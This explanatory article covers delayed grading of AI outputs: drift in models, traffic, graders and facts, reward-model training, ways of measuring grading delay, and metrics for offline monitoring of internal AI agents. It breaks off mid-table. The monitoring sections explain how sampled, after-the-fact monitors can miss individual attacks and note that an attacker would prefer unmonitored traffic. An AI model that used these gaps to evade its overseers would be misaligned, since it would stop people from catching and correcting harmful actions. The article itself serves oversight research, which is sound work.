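# Delayed Grading of AI Outputs: How Late Scores Mislead Oversight and What Reduces the Error

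## What delayed grading is and what can change before the grade arrives

Delayed grading means scoring an AI system's output some time after the system produced it. An output may be an answer to a question, a piece of code, or the record of what an AI agent did (an agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools). A grader is whoever or whatever gives the score. Companies use grades to decide whether a system is fit to release, whether it has got worse since last month, and what to train it on next. Those decisions concern the system now running, but the grades are for outputs produced hours, weeks or months ago.

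### From output to grade

Suppose an airline runs a support assistant that uses a large language model. On 2 March a traveller asks how long she has to claim a refund for a cancelled flight, and the assistant replies that she has 14 days. The software logs the exchange as a trace, which contains the question, the answer and any lookups the assistant made. Reviewers don't have time to read every trace, so a rule selects some of them. The monitoring company Datadog lets its customers select traces by a low automatic score (below 0.5, say), a thumbs-down from the user, an error, or a sampling rate such as 10% of the traces that match. A queue that consists mostly of complaints will have a lower average score than the full set of traces would, however quickly reviewers grade it.

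The trace then goes into a queue for human review. In Datadog's *Annotation Queues*, reviewers see each trace with its full context, including tool calls and earlier automatic evaluations, and attach labels and free-form notes. On 23 March a reviewer opens the refund answer and marks it correct. An analyst adds the mark to the March quality report. On 6 April the airline's managers read the report and decide to let the assistant handle refund questions alone.

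The grading delay is the time from when an output is produced to when its grade is available, which here is 21 days. The decision came two weeks after the grade.

Machine-learning researchers called this gap verification latency before language models became common products. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) distinguishes null latency, where the true label arrives at once, from intermediate latency, where it arrives after a finite wait, and extreme latency, where it never arrives. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) formalize the problem as one in which a model makes a prediction at time t and the true label arrives after an uncertain latency. They add that the model's own decision sometimes determines whether a label arrives at all, which matters for any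 sampled queue. For example, a lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

### Who grades, and why it takes time

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into three types. Code-based graders run fixed checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. They are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they mark valid answers wrong when those answers don't match the expected pattern. Model-based graders are flexible and scale well, but their results vary and must be calibrated against human grading. Human graders set the standard for the other two but are expensive and slow, especially when the work requires experts.

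Model-based graders come in several forms. A model used as a judge reads an output along with written instructions and returns a score. A reward model learns from human judgments to predict how people would rate an output, and developers use its scores to train another model. A monitor reads records of an agent's work and flags suspect behaviour.

Human grades come late mainly because graders are scarce. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a market in which annotation vendors are short of capacity and buyers must book mathematics and coding experts weeks ahead. A typical contract delivers its data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reported that true labels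 for live predictions often arrived after unpredictable delays. One organisation hired freelancers who labelled about 20 items a day, a pace at which a backlog of 1,000 takes 50 working days. Another had spent two to three years on a pipeline for labelling live data by hand, with staffing roughly matched to how fast the data changed.

Automated graders shorten the wait but don't remove it, because many run in batches or start only after a session ends. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and reviews it about 30 minutes later, while the people at the end of Anthropic's monitoring pipeline review roughly thirty summaries a week. Cost can also delay grades. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a call to a strong judge model costs eight times as much as a call to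 a cheap one, so the strong judge scores only a sample. An output outside the sample has no grade from the strong judge until someone goes back to get one.

Some outputs can't be graded yet because the correct answer isn't available, and hiring more graders doesn't shorten the wait. A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the customer complains, days or weeks later, and a hospital may wait months or years to learn whether a risk prediction came true. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval between a decision and its true label the "blind period". *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes a finding by Cabral, Minku and colleagues that software defects came to light between one day and more than 11 years after the change to the code, with medians typically near or below 90 days.

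### The four things that can change

Between 2 March and 6 April, the airline's model may change, and so may the traffic it receives, the grader's standard and the facts the grader judges the answer against.

If the airline replaces the model on 16 March, the mark of 23 March describes a version that travellers can no longer use. Version lag measures how far the model has moved since it produced the graded output, counted in releases or training updates. Here it is one release. The old grader can also be a poor match for the new model. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied hazard-analysis methods from older safety-critical industries to a generic AI laboratory that uses coding agents, which they reconstructed from public documents. They point out that an upgrade changes an agent's behaviour overnight, while the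 monitor remains calibrated to the previous version. They did not confirm that this hazard occurs in practice, but it could arise without any unusual failure.

Traffic changes when, for example, Easter brings many group bookings, which the assistant handles worse than single tickets. Suppose it answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly and 60% of those about groups. With four ordinary questions to every group question, its overall accuracy is 88%. With equal numbers of each, accuracy falls to 77.5%, although the model has not changed. Prati and de Faria warn that ordinary evaluation makes such a shift in the mix look like a decline in the model. For a system that sorts cases into two classes, they recommend tracking the share of actual positives and the share of actual negatives it classifies correctly, since a change in the proportions of the two classes does not necessarily change either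 figure.

A shift in traffic can also make the grader less reliable. *PromptOps* (2026) describes "judge drift", in which a fixed judge model stops agreeing with people because users, company policies or the cases themselves have changed. The model is then grading cases it was not tuned for.

Grader drift, by contrast, is a change over time in the standard a grader applies to the same output. If the airline tells its reviewers on 20 March to fail any refund answer that lacks a link to the claim form, an answer without the link that would have passed on 10 March fails on 23 March. Human preferences also shift without any instruction, both during and after labelling, according to *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*.

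A judge model can change abruptly and without notice, because it usually runs on another company's servers and its owner can update it at any time. Li observes that a fall in the score may then mean a worse product or a changed judge, and the dashboard looks the same in both cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports what happened when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge in a pipeline that selected the best 30% of a set of proposals. With the proposals and instructions held constant, 59% of the selection changed, and the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. This was a single replacement, and probably a bad one. More generally, according to the paper, a newer judge is not reliably stricter or more lenient than an older one, so nobody can correct for the change by assuming that scores will move in a particular direction.

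The facts can change between the answer and the grade. When the airline extends its refund period from 14 to 30 days on 18 March, an answer that was right on the 2nd looks wrong on the 23rd. The reviewer has to know whether to judge the answer by the facts when it was given or by the facts today. The opposite mistake occurs when the answer key is old and the output is new. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a widely used test whose stored answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?" is still China, so a model that correctly names India loses the point. Across five such tests, they judged between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions to be out of date by July 2025. Their automated search for current answers was right in about 90% of the cases they checked by hand, so these percentages are approximate.

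The length of a delay matters less than how much changes during it. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) expresses the delay as a fraction of the period over which the data change. In its simulated streams, a delay a quarter as long as that period counts as safe. When the delay is as long as the period, the labels describe a mixture of old and new, and when it is twice as long, the pattern behind the prediction has gone entirely before its label arrives. By this reasoning, a three-week wait may be harmless for a stable product but very harmful for a model in the middle of training. Several changes can also happen at once, so a score can hold steady when the model gets worse and the judge becomes more lenient. The error in a late score therefore depends on how far, and in which direction, each of the four has moved.

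### Grades that come too late to act on

Now suppose that nothing changes, but the true refund period was seven days from the start. On 23 March the reviewer correctly marks the answer wrong. The grade is accurate and still applies to the assistant now running, but the traveller missed her deadline two weeks earlier.

Delayed grading can do more harm with agents, because they act as well as answer. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control partly by timing, as a situation in which the people in charge can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt what an AI system is doing soon enough to prevent serious harm. One hazard they describe is an order to shut down an agent that comes after the agent has already produced something dangerous. This can happen because the company's procedure for deciding takes too long after safety staff see the need to act, or because the warning sits in a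 queue. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their agent monitoring as offline, meaning that review happens after a session ends. A monitor's risk score may therefore reach the code reviewer after the agent's change has become part of the company's software.

Statistical methods can often correct an outdated average, but they cannot recall a payment or restore a deleted file. Some failures are found only when someone searches the stored records much later. Practical ways to reduce this harm include checking an action before the agent takes it and keeping it reversible until the grade arrives.

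### Delay and grader error

Delay and grading error are separate faults. If a grade would have been wrong even had it arrived the moment the system produced the output, the grader made an error that speed cannot fix. Anthropic gives an example from a test of flight-booking agents, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. The test recorded a failure, and running the check sooner would not have changed that. By contrast, a confirmed fraud report that reaches a bank six weeks after the payment is correct about the payment but may be useless as a guide to the fraud model now in service.

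Waiting can make a grade more accurate. Researchers who predict software defects treat a change to the code as clean if no defect has appeared by the end of a waiting period. A clean label after one day is little evidence that the change has no defects. Cabral, Minku and colleagues considered 90 days a good compromise between getting labels right and limiting the risk that defect patterns change during the wait. In such fields, shortening the delay increases grading errors.

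Grader drift is a borderline case between the two faults. If a judge is always slightly too harsh, the error is constant and a comparison of February with April may still be valid, but the comparison becomes unreliable if the judge turns harsh in March.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Grades also feed back into models through training, where the grader is often a reward model. Lambert sets out the standard method. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers take a language model and add a small output layer, so that it returns a single number, r, for any pair of prompt and answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

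P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all the comparisons, which widens the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding five to every score changes none of them. A score of 3 from this year's reward model may therefore not mean the same as a 3 from last year's. A chosen answer may still be wrong, since the annotator only had to find it better than the alternative. The finished reward model grades new outputs almost at once, but it applies a standard that dates from when the comparisons were made.

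Reinforcement learning uses those scores to change a model. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make text like the high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the altered policy, often for thousands or millions of batches, according to the Manning edition of the textbook. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, continuing to raise the scores eventually produces answers that score well but aren't good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model the policy started as. In Lambert's formulation, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the two models. KL divergence measures how differently two versions of a model distribute probability over outputs, and a larger β keeps the policy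 closer to its starting point.

Data is "on-policy" if the current version of the model produced it, so in the strict sense an answer stops being on-policy at the next update. The term is used more loosely for human comparisons. Lambert accepts data from the current family of models, reasoning that closely related models write in similar ways. When grades arrive weekly for six weeks, the last batches may not fit even this looser definition well, because they may include grades for answers that the model in training no longer gives.

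## Measuring the delay

To judge a late grade, an operator has to know how late it is and which system it describes. Both are easy to record at the time and hard to reconstruct later.

### What to log

Eight fields cover most needs. The right-hand column shows the airline's refund answer, with some details added to the story.

| Field | What to record | The refund answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time produced | When the system gave the answer or took the action | 2 March |
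| Model version | The provider's most specific identifier, plus settings | The version in use until 16 March |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that the operator gives the model | February wording |
| Time sampled | When the output entered the review queue | 3 March |
| Time graded | When the grade became available | 23 March |
| Grader version | The reviewer and the edition of the instructions, or the judge model and its prompt | Instructions of 20 March |
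| Time a person saw it | When someone able to act on the grade first read it | 6 April |
| Time of action | When that person's decision took effect | 8 April |

The model's name alone is a poor record of what was running. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), providers may change the software, the hardware or the model itself even under "version-pinned" access, which customers take to mean that the model stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes, including further training, a new system prompt, quantization (storing the model's numbers at lower precision) and routing errors that send requests to a misconfigured server. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name. The balance of harmful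 to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the tests, but a log with only the name would show both sets of outputs as coming from one version.

A customer can look for unannounced changes to a model by sending it the same test questions every day. Some providers also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* showed that these are sensitive enough to reveal a single step of extra training. However, only 23% of the endpoints reachable in that study through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. When the test answers shift, the operator should enter a new version in the log from that date.

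When an agent works for hours, the measured delay depends on the starting time chosen. If the agent deletes a file at 9:00, ends its session at 17:00 and is reviewed at 17:30, the delay is half an hour from the end of the session but eight and a half hours from the deletion. Assessing harm requires the longer figure, so the log should record the time of each action.

### Splitting the delay into stages

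With these times, the airline can break down the 37 days between the refund answer and the resulting change. The answer took one day to enter the queue and waited 20 days for a reviewer. The grade then sat for 14 days until the managers read the March report, and they took two more days to carry out their decision. Hiring more reviewers would shorten only the 20 days in the queue. A weekly report would cut the 14-day wait to seven days at most and would probably cost much less than hiring.

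Averages are safer than medians for comparing stages, because the average times of the stages add up to the average total, while their medians usually don't add up to the median total. Suppose three outputs wait 1, 1 and 10 days to enter the queue, and then 10, 1 and 1 days for a grade. Each stage has a median of one day, but the median total is 11 days.

A median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases take. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) gives waiting times for the 49,770 code changes proposed to Galaxy, a scientific computing platform. Accepted changes had a median wait of 0.30 days, or about seven hours, but a mean of 9.51 days. With rejected changes included, the median rose only to 0.41 days, while the mean more than doubled to 20.85. An operator who published only the median would report a wait of a few hours,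 so it is better to also give a high percentile, such as the wait that 95% of outputs stay under.

If a grade reveals that an agent has done damage, the record should have separate times for containment (stopping the harm), recovery (restoring a safe state) and eradication (preventing a repeat). A single "time of action" is too coarse because containment may take a minute and recovery a week. Computer-security teams divide their response into these three parts, and *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) applies the same division to AI agents.

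### Why finished grades make the delay look short

The Galaxy figures leave out 1,394 proposed changes that were still open when the study ended. Grading dashboards commonly leave out ungraded outputs too, since these have no grading delay to average.

Suppose the airline's sampling rule picks 100 outputs from 2 March, and its reviewers grade every Monday. By 24 March they have graded 60: 35 after seven days, 20 after 14 days and five, including the refund answer, after 21 days. The median delay is seven days for the 60 graded outputs (the delay of the 30th fastest) but 14 days for all 100 (the delay of the 50th fastest). The airline can work out the second median before the last 40 grades arrive because those outputs have already waited longer than any graded one.

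Epidemiologists call this bias right truncation. It arises when they estimate a disease's incubation period during an outbreak, because people who take longer to fall ill haven't yet entered the data. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of COVID-19 in early 2020 that put the mean incubation period at 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with one. Based on the uncorrected estimate, a 10-day quarantine would capture 99% of cases, but based on the corrected one, a 14-day quarantine was needed. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the error can reach half of the true mean.

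Growth has the same effect on a grading queue. When traffic rises quickly, recent outputs make up more of the pool, and any that already have grades must have been graded quickly. The average delay for grades that arrived this week can therefore fall even when grading is no faster. Charniga and colleagues recommend following cases forward from their starting dates, which here means grouping outputs by the day the system produced them. Delays in the latest groups will still look too short. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* deals with the same problem in infection counts, and its simplest remedy is to drop the last few dates or flag them as unreliable.

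### Using the outputs that still wait

Dropping recent dates throws away information. If an output has waited eight days without a grade, its delay is longer than eight days. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method from medical statistics, uses this information. It treats the output as "censored", meaning that its final delay is unknown, and counts it as waiting for the eight days observed.

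At each delay t at which at least one grade arrived, let n be the number of outputs known to be waiting just before t, and d the number that got their grades at t. The estimated share still without a grade after t days is the product of one factor for each such delay up to t:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n)

Now add 100 outputs that the airline sampled from 16 March. By 24 March they are eight days old. Reviewers graded 25 of them after seven days, and 75 still wait. Together with the outputs from 2 March, they give this calculation:

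| Delay (days) | Waiting just before (n) | Graded (d) | 1 − d/n | Share still ungraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 200 | 60 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 14 | 65 | 20 | 0.69 | 48% |
| 21 | 45 | 5 | 0.89 | 43% |

After seven days, 140 outputs had no grade, but the second row starts from 65 because the other 75 are too new to have reached day 14. These leave the count after day eight. The median is the point where the share of outputs without a grade first falls to 50% or below, here 14 days. Using only the 85 finished grades would give a median of seven days and put the share graded within a week at 71%, compared with an estimate of 30%. Dividing the 80 grades that came within 14 days by all 200 outputs would give 40%, which is below the estimate of 52% because it counts the newer outputs as ungraded at an age they haven't reached.

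Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that the method works only if censoring carries no information about what would have happened next. Outputs censored because they are recent usually meet this condition, but outputs that a reviewer deleted because they were too hard do not. The condition also fails if the queue is slowing down. Reviewers graded 35 of the older outputs in the first week but only 25 of the newer ones, which may be chance or the start of a backlog. The airline should calculate separate curves for earlier and later weeks before it relies on the pooled one. The right-hand end of a curve rests on few cases, so Clark and colleagues suggest cutting the plot off before the follow-up ends.

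*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies the same formula to software flaws, with unfixed flaws as the waiting cases. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (2026) uses censoring for online discussions of AI agents, where the event is the first comment that shows signs of checking a claim. The paper notes that a figure that includes unchecked threads measures something different from the median among checked threads. Operators should therefore label their figures "median of finished grades" or "estimated median of all sampled outputs".

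Neither label covers outputs that the sampling rule did not select. If the rule selects 10% of traffic, the other 90% may never get a grade, and a median delay of 14 days describes only the sampled 10%. The sampling rate should therefore appear next to the median. Outputs without grades should also stay in the data. Prati and de Faria do this with an "observation mask", which records whether each case's label is available yet.

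### How far the model has moved

The simplest measure of movement is version lag. Counting it in releases is easy, but this gives a corrected typo in the system prompt the same weight as a new model, and it misses unannounced changes like the one in ChatGPT-5.

Developers who train a model measure the delay in updates instead. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the model writes answers while training continues, so one answer can span several updates. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) therefore separates the lag that builds up while an answer is being written from the lag that builds up while it waits to enter training. If an answer begins under version 100, ends under version 104 and enters training at version 110, its lag is four updates from writing and six from waiting. A shorter queue can remove only the six. The count doesn't show how much lag training can tolerate, or how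 much the model has changed, since ten small updates may change a model less than one large one.

A more direct approach is to give two versions the same requests and count how often they behave differently. *RADE* (2026) defines this "behavioral drift" as the probability that consecutive versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If the airline's new assistant chooses a different type of outcome for 20 of 500 stored requests, the drift is 4%. The change may be an improvement, so the airline needs to inspect those 20 requests. The measure misses changes within a type, such as an assistant answering "30 days" where it used to answer "14 days". Random variation also inflates it. In a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites,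 the same version of a model gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. The airline should run the old version twice to measure its own baseline before interpreting the 4%.

KL divergence compares the probabilities behind the answers. If P(x) is the old model's probability of giving answer x, and Q(x) is the new model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

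Suppose the old assistant answers a question about refunds with "14 days" 80% of the time and "30 days" 20% of the time, while the new one gives each answer half of the time. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. For identical models, it is zero. Swapping the two models gives about 0.22, so a report has to state the direction. Starting from the old model suits delayed grading because the old model produced the graded outputs.

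A proof in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Even a small average of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens. At a divergence of 2, the new model gives a typical answer from the old model only about a seventh of the probability that the old model gave it. Whoever reports the divergence must therefore say whether it is per token or per answer.

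Nobody can list every possible answer, so developers estimate the sum from a sample. They draw answers from the old model, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each one, and average the results. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the random error by calculating the exact divergence over all possible next tokens at each position, instead of using only the sampled token. Both methods need probabilities from both models, which a laboratory has for its own models but a customer often lacks.

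A more serious weakness of KL divergence for oversight is that it gives little weight to rare behaviour. Suppose an agent used to delete a customer's files once in 100,000 tasks and now does so once in 1,000. The divergence, measured only on whether the agent deletes the files, is about 0.0009, some 200 times smaller than in the refund example, although the danger has grown a hundredfold. Harmless rewording, meanwhile, can raise the divergence. A low KL divergence is reasonable evidence that an old average still roughly applies, but it can't show that an old safety check still applies.

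The last measure is the share of today's outputs that come from a version with at least one grade. Computing it requires no access to the model's workings. The airline installed its new model on the morning of 16 March and graded none of its outputs until the 23rd. On 22 March the share was zero, and every quality score on the dashboard was for a model no longer in use. The next day the share was 100%, based on 25 grades. Because one grade is enough for all of a version's outputs to count, the operator should show the number of grades for each version next to the share, and preferably the number for each kind of request. A changed system prompt should count as a new version for this measure.

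### What laboratories could disclose

Outsiders need similar figures to judge how AI companies oversee the agents they use internally. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 fellowship report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers offline monitoring, in which monitors pass suspicious records to people. Companies test such a pipeline with synthetic attacks, which are records written to contain harmful acts a misaligned agent might commit.

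The report recommends that companies publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the fraction of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends that synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because the review and escalation rates mean little otherwise. If a company monitors 90% of its outputs, 80% of synthetic attacks reach human review, and reviewers escalate 75% of those, the pipeline catches 54% of attacks. This assumes that attacks are no more common in the unmonitored 10%, where a capable attacker would prefer to act.

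GovAI found that the existing disclosures did not contain enough information for this calculation. Anthropic had published how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged record before anyone reads it. OpenAI had reported that its monitor caught everything its employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

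In June 2026, Google DeepMind set out three measures, coverage, recall and time-to-response, in *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026). Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) define them in the company's technical report, *GDM AI Control Roadmap*. For monitoring after the fact, coverage is the fraction of internal agent traffic that monitors read, and recall is the fraction of records with misaligned behaviour that they correctly flag. Phuong, Jenner and colleagues propose to estimate recall by telling a stand-in model to attempt attacks in a sealed test environment. Time-to-response is the time from the flag to the investigation.

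The targets depend on how much damage the agents could do. While models can cause only minor, reversible harm and attacks are rare, Phuong and colleagues accept a small representative sample and a response within a week. As the potential for harm grows, they want coverage of about 99% and a response within 24 hours. They defend sampling in the early phase by calculating that if monitors read a random 25% of traffic and an agent attempts an attack more than 15 times, the chance that the sample includes at least one attempt is about 99%. But if monitors flag only half of the attacks they read (a recall of 50%), it takes about 35 attempts to reach the same chance of at least one flag, and most of those attempts would go unnoticed at the time. Sampling on this scale can reveal that an agent persistently attempts attacks, but can't be relied on to stop any particular one.

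DeepMind's time-to-response measure also excludes the delay before the flag. If an agent sabotages some code on Monday, the monitor flags it on Friday and an investigator opens the case on Saturday, the time-to-response is one day, which meets the strictest target. GovAI's measure, which runs from attack to detection, would include the four days before the flag. A company should publish both measures because delays can occur before or after the flag. Diario TI (2026) reported alerts within minutes at OpenAI but human review that ran days late at Anthropic.

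Time to detection can be biased in the same way as the airline's dashboard if a company averages only the attacks it caught. Suppose its monitors flag 30 of 50 synthetic attacks, with a median delay of two hours, and never flag the other 20. Two hours is the delay of the 15th fastest detection. The median for all 50 attacks is the delay of the 25th fastest, which could be a day or more.

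## Estimating how wrong a late score is

Errors from changes in the grader, the model and the traffic can add up or offset one another, so it helps to write the total error in a late score as their sum.

### The error as a sum

Let F(v, c, g) be the failure rate of model version v on traffic c when graders apply standard g. A late report gives F(old v, old c, present g), because today's graders scored an old version's outputs on old traffic. The managers want F(new v, new c, right g), where the right g means correct instructions and current facts, applied without mistakes. A change in the facts therefore changes the right g, and a reviewer who judges by an outdated refund period is applying the wrong one.

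The error is the reported rate minus the wanted rate. Changing one argument at a time splits it into three terms:

Grader term = F(old v, old c, present g) − F(old v, old c, right g)

Model term = F(old v, old c, right g) − F(new v, old c, right g)

Traffic term = F(new v, old c, right g) − F(new v, new c, right g)

The intermediate rates cancel when the terms are added, so the sum is exact. A negative total means the report makes the system look better than it is.

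In the earlier Easter example, the airline's assistant fails on 5% of ordinary questions and 40% of questions about group bookings, and group bookings rise from a fifth of the questions to half. Suppose a new assistant fails on only 4% and 30% respectively, but the reviewers have become too strict and fail acceptable answers amounting to 3% of all outputs.

| Version | Traffic | Standard | Failure rate | Difference from the next row |
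|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Present | 15.0% | +3.0 (grader term) |
| Old | Old | Right | 12.0% | +2.8 (model term) |
| New | Old | Right | 9.2% | −7.8 (traffic term) |
| New | New | Right | 17.0% | |

The report is only two points too low because strict reviewers and a better model offset most of the effect of the new traffic. If the airline corrected only the reviewers' strictness, the error would grow from two points to five. If the reviewers had instead been too lenient and passed three points of real failures, the report would show 9%, which is eight points too low.

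The sizes of the model and traffic terms depend on which of the two is changed first. If the traffic is changed before the model, the traffic term is −10.5 and the model term is +5.5, but the total is still −2. Prati and de Faria describe the same ambiguity in splitting a change in a classifier's score. One of their formulas multiplies the change in each group's score by the group's average share of the traffic, and the change in its share by its average score. For the airline, this gives a model term of +4.15 and a traffic term of −9.15, halfway between the results of the two orders. Whoever reports the terms should say which method produced them.

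An operator can't fill in the whole table from a late report but can get some of it early. The airline can count group questions on the day they arrive, since counting them requires no grades. Regrading old outputs whose grades are known reveals the grader term, and a small sample of fresh grades can correct the total. The formula also leaves out error due to chance. A 15% failure rate based on 60 grades has a margin of error of about nine points either way, far more than the two-point error in this example.

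### A slow rise and a sudden one

Suppose the failure rate rises by 0.5 percentage points a week and grades arrive three weeks late. If the true rate today is 8%, the newest grades show 6.5%. The late scores stay 1.5 points too low for as long as the rate keeps rising at that pace, so a chart of them still has the correct slope.

A four-week average adds two more weeks of lag, because its outputs are on average two weeks older than the newest ones. The total lag is then five weeks, and the report is 2.5 points low. Prati and de Faria derive the equivalent result for an average that gives each output slightly less weight as it ages. Its lag also settles at a constant under a steady trend.

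An operator could correct each unaveraged score by adding 1.5 points, but only while the trend lasts. If the rise stopped two weeks ago, the true rate is 7%, and adding 1.5 points to the reported 6.5% gives 8%, one point too high.

When quality drops suddenly, many failures can occur before any grade reflects the drop. Suppose a new release raises the failure rate from 2% to 6% in a system that produces 10,000 outputs a day, and grades take 21 days. The release causes 400 extra failures a day, so 8,400 have occurred before the first grade of its outputs arrives. A 14-day average of the failure rate then starts to rise, but it still includes outputs from before the release, so it reaches 4% on day 28 and the full 6% only on day 35, after 14,000 extra failures.

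The delay also misleads after a repair. If the airline sees the first daily figures and withdraws the release on day 25, grades of the release's outputs keep arriving until day 46. The 14-day average peaks ten days after the repair and returns to 2% only on day 60. Managers who read it as a description of the current system may conclude that the repair failed and make another, unnecessary change.

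An average over fewer days reacts sooner but varies more by chance. If reviewers grade 100 of each day's outputs, they should find about two failures a day before the release and six after it, so a day with four could belong to either period. Over three days, the expected counts are six and 18, which are much easier to tell apart. A three-day average shows the full rise on day 24. For a rise from 2% to 2.5%, even 14 days are too few to tell the two rates apart, since the expected counts are 28 and 35.

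### Late scores and biased scores

In both cases the late score was correct for an earlier date. This holds only if the graded outputs are a fair sample of what the system produced at that time. According to Prati and de Faria, delay merely shifts an estimate in time when neither the length of the wait nor which labels arrive depends on the model or the true label. If either does, the score can be wrong for every date.

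Suppose the airline samples 100 answers a week and 10% of them are wrong. Reviewers pass the correct ones after a week but send the wrong ones to a specialist, who takes three weeks. A report on the last four weeks' answers would include 270 correct answers and only ten wrong ones, all from the oldest week. It would give a failure rate of 3.6%, although the rate was 10% every week. Here the airline can remove the bias by reporting only on weeks old enough for all their grades to have arrived.

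Waiting doesn't help if some grades never arrive, as with rejected loan applicants. In Prati and de Faria's simulation of such a lender, the lender always learns later whether approved applicants repay, but only a random 10% of those the model flags as risky get a label. Most of the bad risks the model catches therefore drop out of the data, and measured recall, the share of truly bad risks that the model flags, is 43 percentage points too low on average, whether labels are immediate or late. When every label arrived, but late, the average error was below one point. The simulation had no drift, so it shows the error caused by missing labels but not that delay is harmless.

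Missing grades can also make a system look better than it is. If people review only the records that a monitor flags, every attack they find is one that the monitor caught. Measured recall is then 100%, no matter how many attacks the monitor missed.

A difference in waiting times biases some measures but not others. Prati and de Faria report a simulated run in which confirming a fraud took 60 steps and clearing a legitimate case took five. Measured recall was 0.859 and true recall was 0.711, a gap they attribute to the excess of quickly confirmed cases among the labels. Chance is a more likely explanation, because recall depends only on the actual frauds, which all wait about equally long, and the average error over 200 runs of another simulation with similar delays was only −0.003. An overall failure rate, as in the airline's case, depends on both failures and successes, so a difference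 in their waiting times can bias it.

They propose filling in each missing label with the model's own estimate of how likely each answer is, after adjusting those estimates to fit the labels that have arrived. They tested the method on 284,807 real card transactions with simulated gaps in the labels, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of alarms that are right. The true F1 was 0.012. Filling the gaps with unadjusted estimates gave 0.947, while adjusted estimates gave 0.011. When they added delay to the gaps, the adjusted method underestimated recall by 14 points and F1 by about two-thirds. If the delay is longer than the period that the score covers, no labels from that period have arrived, so the score is based entirely on the model's own estimates.

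### How quickly labels lose their value

The largest experiment on late labels, *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measured how much they harm a model that learns from them. The researchers trained image classifiers on streams of pictures in date order. At each step, the model classified a new batch of up to 128 images and then received the labels for a batch from d steps earlier. The researchers scored each prediction against its true label immediately, so the delay affected training but not the scores.

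The experiments used four datasets. The tasks were to name the region where a photo was taken, identify a landmark, classify land use from satellite images, and tell male from female students in American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013. The table gives the final accuracy of a model that simply waits for its labels.

| Task | No delay | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo location | 20.3% | 15.8% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
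| Landmarks | 24.1% | 16.3% | 15.3% | 14.8% |
| Satellite images | 63.0% | 60.5% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Yearbook portraits | 97.0% | 92.0% | 76.5% | 63.0% |

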